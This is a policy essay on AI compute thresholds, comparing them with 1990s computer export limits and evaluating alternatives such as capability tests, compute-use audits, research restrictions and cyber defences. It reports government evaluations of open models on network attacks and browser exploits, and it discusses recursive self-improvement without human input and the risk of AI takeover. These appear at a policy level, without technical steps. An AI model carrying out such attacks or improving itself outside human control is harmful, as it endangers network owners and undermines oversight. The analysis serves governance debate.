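The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a limit on computer exports makes sense only if some important military uses need fast computers, hostile countries can carry out those uses, and governments can control the computers.

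They turned this into a test with two bounds for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that governments cannot control because it is small, cheap, widely sold or available from other suppliers. A limit below that speed burdens sellers without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for a dangerous use that uncontrollable computers cannot already handle, since a higher limit would let that use through.

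In 1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Several military uses, including sonar and radar signal processing, started at about 7,000, and others, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense, but only briefly, because they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They recommended a review at least once a year.

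Many uses had already fallen below the lower bound. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and the basic calculations for nuclear weapons could be done on computers that export controls could not effectively restrict. Goodman and colleagues treated these uses as beyond control and asked whether enough other uses remained to justify a limit. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found controls still viable but "much weaker than in the past".

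The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the 1995 study offered no real evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and had not examined what hostile countries would do with them. The government had relaxed the rules despite these gaps, and the number of export licences it issued fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO found that Russia, China and similar countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The test depends on accurate estimates of both bounds, and officials under pressure from industry may accept a weak estimate of the lower one.

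### The test applied to 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

For AI, the lower bound is the largest training run that someone could complete without a government being able to notice or prevent it. This bound depends on who is doing the training. The table uses the cautious estimate for a gaming card and Clark's assumptions for the H100s.

| Hardware | Training compute in a year (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
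|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty leaves undeclared | 4 × 10^23 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Covenant-72B's participants (whole run) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 H100s in a shipping container | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 H100s in an inconspicuous building | 2.5 × 10^25 | 250% | 25% |

Both thresholds are far above what a hobbyist can reach. A state that hid 1,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in about five months, which would be a serious problem for a treaty that banned such runs. Such hidden training matters less for the European rule, which mainly applies to companies that sell their models openly.

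The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues does worse on this half of the test. Sixteen undeclared H100s would take two and a half years to reach its cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only nine days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which developers need approval. The limit on hardware therefore helps somewhat to enforce the cap but does very little to enforce the approval rule.

The upper bound is much less certain, because nobody has measured the minimum training compute for a dangerous capability. But a threshold on new training runs can't remove an ability that a downloadable model already has. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of Kimi K3 from July 2026. In one of ten attempts, it completed the 32-step network attack on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. In another test, models had to exploit 41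 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

Training thresholds can therefore no longer keep people from getting a model that sometimes breaks into weakly defended networks. In July, they could still have affected who had a model that reliably takes over a browser. That may not last, because by October an open model could do the somewhat easier task of turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

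On this evidence, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is probably too high. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, some models well ahead of the open ones fall below it. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP looks better placed. The open models that Epoch AI examined from around the start of 2026 took 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a much lower threshold would then have covered many models no more capable than ones anybody could download. Both judgements are rough because developers disclose little about their training runs.

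### Limits that rose and thresholds that may have to fall

Computer limits rose because cheap hardware got faster and pushed up the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues noticed that the upper bound also moves, because the computing power needed for a given military use tended to "drift downward" as algorithms improved. People often claimed that scientists with poor hardware wrote better algorithms to compensate, but Goodman and colleagues could not check that claim for Russia or China. Faster hardware had more influence on policy.

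For AI, the balance is reversed, because methods improve much faster than chips get cheaper. The lower bound rises slowly while the upper bound falls quickly, so a regulator who wants to keep covering the same capability has to lower the threshold. At the threefold rate, the regulator would have to cut it tenfold about every two years. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^23 in a little over six years, and a run of that size costs $70,000 at Clark's prices.

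Lowering a threshold is also harder politically than raising one. When the government raised the computer limits, it freed companies from paperwork, and the industry lobbied for every increase. Cutting the American AI threshold to 10^25 would have raised the number of models above it from three to about eighteen, based on Epoch AI's minimum counts for May 2026. Further cuts would affect smaller companies, then universities, and eventually people with a few graphics cards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold instead, to 10^26.

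If the upper bound ever falls below what one person's computer can do, no threshold will pass the test for that capability. The United States has already accepted this for basic nuclear weapon design, which an ordinary computer can handle. It could do so because a country also needs fissile material to build a bomb and nuclear test data to design an advanced one. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen would still need a laboratory and biological materials, which governments can control, but someone who uses it to break into computers needs little more than an internet connection.

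## How the rules could change, and what each change would cost

Premise 5 is that regulators cannot adjust the rules in time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and a threshold stays fixed for three years, a developer just below it can train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the threshold was set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that recent government steps are already at least a year behind the technology. Some responses only require changing a number in an existing law, while others require tests, auditors or inspectors that mostly do not exist yet.

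### A lower compute threshold

The best-known proposal to lower the American threshold comes from Anthropic (2026), which the rules would cover. In June 2026 it recommended federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in the state laws. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. According to Anthropic's summary, the government could block a dangerous model and impose fines tied to the company's global revenue. Amodei compares this to aircraft regulation.

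Cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of better methods if they improve efficiency threefold a year, one year if tenfold, and less than seven months if sixtyfold. It would also bring many of the recent Claude models that, according to McCandlish, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train back under the rules.

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies. In October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than startups and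 independent developers, so safety rules could protect the large laboratories from competition. He also noted that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

That comparison makes the proposal look broader than it is. The largest runs may take 10^27 FLOP, but if McCandlish is right, some models that advanced the frontier this year were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. The June proposal also exempts a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $20 million research budget, however much compute it uses. Sacks's objection is stronger against a compute threshold that ignores company size, such as the European one. The objection would also apply to the October bill if that bill dropped or weakened the June exemptions.

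Regulators would also have more work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many would come from the same few companies, which could reuse much of their paperwork, but someone would still have to evaluate each model.

If a regulator kept lowering the threshold as methods improved, it would eventually cover universities and then hobbyists. The table shows when this would happen if the threshold started at 10^25 FLOP. It uses Clark's assumptions for the H100s and the cautious estimate for the gaming card. University hardware varies widely, so the first two rows are only examples.

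| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cutting the threshold 3-fold a year | Cutting it 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster: 100 H100s for three months | 6 × 10^23 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Small research group: 8 H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Hobbyist: one RTX 5090 for a year | 2.5 × 10^21 | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Hobbyist: one night of autoresearch | 10^19 | 13 years | 6 years |

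Faster chips would bring all these dates forward. A European-style threshold could fall about sixteenfold before it affected a well-equipped university, and about 4,000-fold before it affected someone training on one card for a year. At the threefold rate, regulators can keep lowering the threshold for a few years without affecting academics much.

Under Anthropic's revenue and spending tests, universities and hobbyists would stay exempt even if the threshold fell to 10^22 FLOP. But whether a company had to comply would then depend on its size and hardly at all on the compute threshold, because any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research trains models far larger than that. The tests answer Sacks's objection, but they also exempt the kind of firm for which premise 3 is most plausible, one that spends a few million dollars on a single training run and uses methods other people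 published.

### Testing models, or choosing developers by size

Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that total training compute will become a steadily worse guide to capability if reinforcement learning keeps producing large gains with little compute.

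But a capability threshold needs reliable measurements and qualified assessors, and few of either exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed framework for being much less specific about how to measure models, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessments than about how federal law should override state law. This would leave most of that work to policymakers. Barnett adds that even a good benchmark score is hard to translate into a level of risk.

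California has started to build the missing institutions. It recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. But a test can be useful before anyone knows how to convert its result into a probability of disaster. A model that completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, like the one AISI uses, needs a closer look however much compute it was trained with.

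Tests of a developer's size are simpler because companies already keep accounts and payrolls. Besides Anthropic's financial tests, a proposed California initiative, *AI Worker Protection*, defines a frontier company partly by whether it has either its main AI research site in the state or at least 100 people there who work mainly on frontier AI. Such rules cover a large laboratory even when it trains an unusually efficient model. Counting staff will probably work less well as agents take over more of the research, since a company could then do the work of several hundred researchers with a few dozen. Spending is a better measure because agents and experiments both use chips that somebody has to pay for.

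Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that apply from 9 December 2026. Liability needs no compute threshold, so better methods don't weaken it. But it works by making companies pay for harm, and some of the attacks in this debate could cost more than a small firm is worth.

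The table compares how well each rule would reach the three kinds of developer in this argument.

| Rule | Large laboratory with an efficient model | Small firm just below 10^25 FLOP | Individual unknown to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold lowered to 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability test | Yes | Only if somebody tests the model | No |
| Revenue, spending or staff | Yes | No | No |
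| Liability for harm | Yes | Only as far as it can pay | Only after the harm, if police find the person |

All of these rules would miss an individual who trains a dangerous model at home and tells nobody. A lower threshold might make this illegal, but regulators would still depend on the person to report it. The companies that supply hobbyists are easier to regulate. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, which shows that a provider can restrict its customers' research. Someone with an open-weight agent could ignore that restriction.

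### Watching the compute used for research

A threshold on training runs ignores the experiments that produce better methods, although laboratories spend more on research than on final training. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use all their compute. They work with the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop and how governments could slow it down. The plan has four steps:

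1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, who started the job, and the code and data for research jobs.
2. It converts different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. Experiments on algorithms and data count, as does running a model to help with those experiments.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the compute that it says did not improve capabilities.
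4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

The company could then promise to limit the share of its compute that goes to making AI more capable, or a government could order it to. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 64 per cent of a company's compute to 19 per cent, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

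Companies could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research, or by running it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's compute, the error for a company with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would be about 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The auditors would also see only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that frontier laboratories together used less than half.

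The plan sensibly leaves hobbyists alone. Even under a 15 per cent cap, a laboratory of OpenAI's size could use the equivalent of about 255,000 H100s for capability research. But the cap would make premise 4 somewhat stronger. If laboratories made discoveries more slowly, findings from universities and home users would account for a larger share of progress, and small firms outside the plan could use those findings.

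*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several other limits, all for large American developers. A company might have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to customers and 25 per cent to safety research. It would also have to publish the code and results from its safety research, which should discourage it from disguising capability research as safety work. But anything in the published code that also improved capabilities would be available to everyone.

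They also suggest that companies be allowed to use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Laboratories' research agents would then be about as advanced as the best open-weight ones, which trail closed models by four to ten months. Unless the rule also bound customers, a hobbyist with an ordinary subscription could do research with a newer model than the laboratory that made it could. Hobbyists would no longer have worse agents than laboratories, but they would still be far behind because laboratories have vastly more chips.

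California may become the first state to try something similar. In November, its governor recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement, described in the recommendations as an AI model designing its own successor without human input, and to order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These are only recommendations, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

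The legislature would have to choose its definition carefully. Read literally, the description excludes autoresearch, because the agent is improving a tiny model that will never replace it and a person writes the instructions. It might also exclude a laboratory that has an employee approve each design its AI produces. A broader definition, such as any use of AI to improve the training of AI, would cover both the laboratory and everyone who ran Karpathy's program overnight. A minimum size for the company or its research budget would solve most of that problem. The recommended baseline standards for all AI developers raise the same question of scope, since a student who publishes a small model is also a developer.

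Amodei now supports limits of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could see experiments that a count of training FLOP would miss, though their access currently depends on the company's consent. Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

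### Restricting research and small clusters

Barnett goes further in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026. He argues that governments should keep the option of halting AI development even if they don't want to use it now. A government that waited could still replace an unreliable monitoring system or force companies to accept inspections, but it could not undo the spread of better training methods or prove that every copy of a dangerous model was gone.

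Barnett therefore supports research restrictions as part of any long halt. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which Barnett uses as a model, would not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be declared. A cluster of 16 can complete about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, and the gains applied fully to runs of that size, a year-long run on such a cluster could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in about five years. If research restrictions slowed the gains to about 1.7-fold a year, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale, it would take about ten years.

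Enforcing the restrictions would be hard. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret project would struggle to hide their absence. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Barnett also warns that tracking people would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. If an agent on a home computer could make important discoveries, inspectors would have to watch millions of people who had never worked in AI. So far, agents have mostly found better settings for small models, which doesn't suggest that they can make such discoveries yet.

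How much the restrictions would harm science depends on how precisely a government can define the forbidden work. Barnett wants to restrict only research that makes AI more capable in general, so that people keep the benefits of narrower systems. Such research is difficult to identify. The Transformer's inventors, for example, tested it mainly on translation, and an official reading their paper in 2017 would have had little reason to classify it as general AI research. A licensing body could also make the opposite mistake and block useful narrow work on translation, medicine or weather forecasting for years. In the United States, a ban on publishing training code would also face the argument, accepted in the *Junger* case, that source code is protected speech.

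Restricting small clusters would intrude on people's privacy. Barnett proposes that new AI chips report their location constantly and stop working if they cannot, and that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres instead. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns to detect training spread across many sites. These measures would be tolerable for racks of data-centre chips, which few individuals own. If they were applied to gaming cards, they would let a government track computers in millions of homes and would push researchers who now work privately onto machines that a cloud company controls.

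A government would get most of the benefit by restricting research only at a few dozen large companies. Industry produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue, and hobbyists produced none, so these restrictions would slow progress much more than restrictions on everybody else. They would also be far easier to enforce. The exempted research would continue to erode the cap, but slowly, unless home agents became much better than they are now.

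Some supporters of a slowdown had hoped to avoid restricting research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would make new methods public and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. On 5 December 2026, after McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN argued in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the plan might already be failing because frontier models need so little compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

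If that guess is right, 16 hidden H100s would take 250 years and 1,000 would take four, so the plan is not failing yet. A state that could hide 10,000 would take about five months. When each model needs less compute, a secret project can be smaller, and a third user reasonably concluded that any pause would have to be shorter.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it, so governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Taken alone, this argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any time. But the measures Barnett recommends for now are modest: finding out who owns the chips, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. A government would also want most of these to enforce an ordinary compute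 threshold. Restrictions on research are much more burdensome, and the evidence from home experiments is a poor reason to adopt them.

### Accepting diffusion and investing in defences

If governments cannot stop capabilities from spreading, they can prepare for them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing the development of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can catch up. The November sequel adds that AI is likely to be among the best defensive tools. If compute thresholds require large developers to test their strongest models, a government can learn of a dangerous capability before smaller developers can reproduce it.

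The time this provides depends mainly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. They do so much sooner than a firm training below the European threshold, which would need about two years. A defence programme therefore has to produce results within months, unless governments also restrict the release of the most dangerous models.

A few months can be enough for software. Faster updates would have closed the gap that let Epoch AI's researchers turn published Firefox fixes into attacks. Hospitals and water companies often lack the staff to install updates quickly, so public money for their security would probably protect more people than another cut in the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. Governments could also require laboratories to give software maintainers early access to new models, so maintainers can find flaws before attackers do.

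Biological threats are harder to defend against, because a vaccine or a new ventilation system takes much longer than a software update. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is cheaper and can start before any dangerous model exists, but it fails if a supplier doesn't take part. Where there is no good defence, allowing diffusion means accepting the harm, so Barnett's argument for restraint is much stronger. A year's delay also helps only if somebody uses it. Dean and Larsen think the year their cap might gain would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on more durable controls.

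Unlike any rule based on training, better defences work against people whom regulators never find. A hospital that repairs a flaw within a day is protected whether the attacker downloaded a model, rented chips abroad or trained a model at home.
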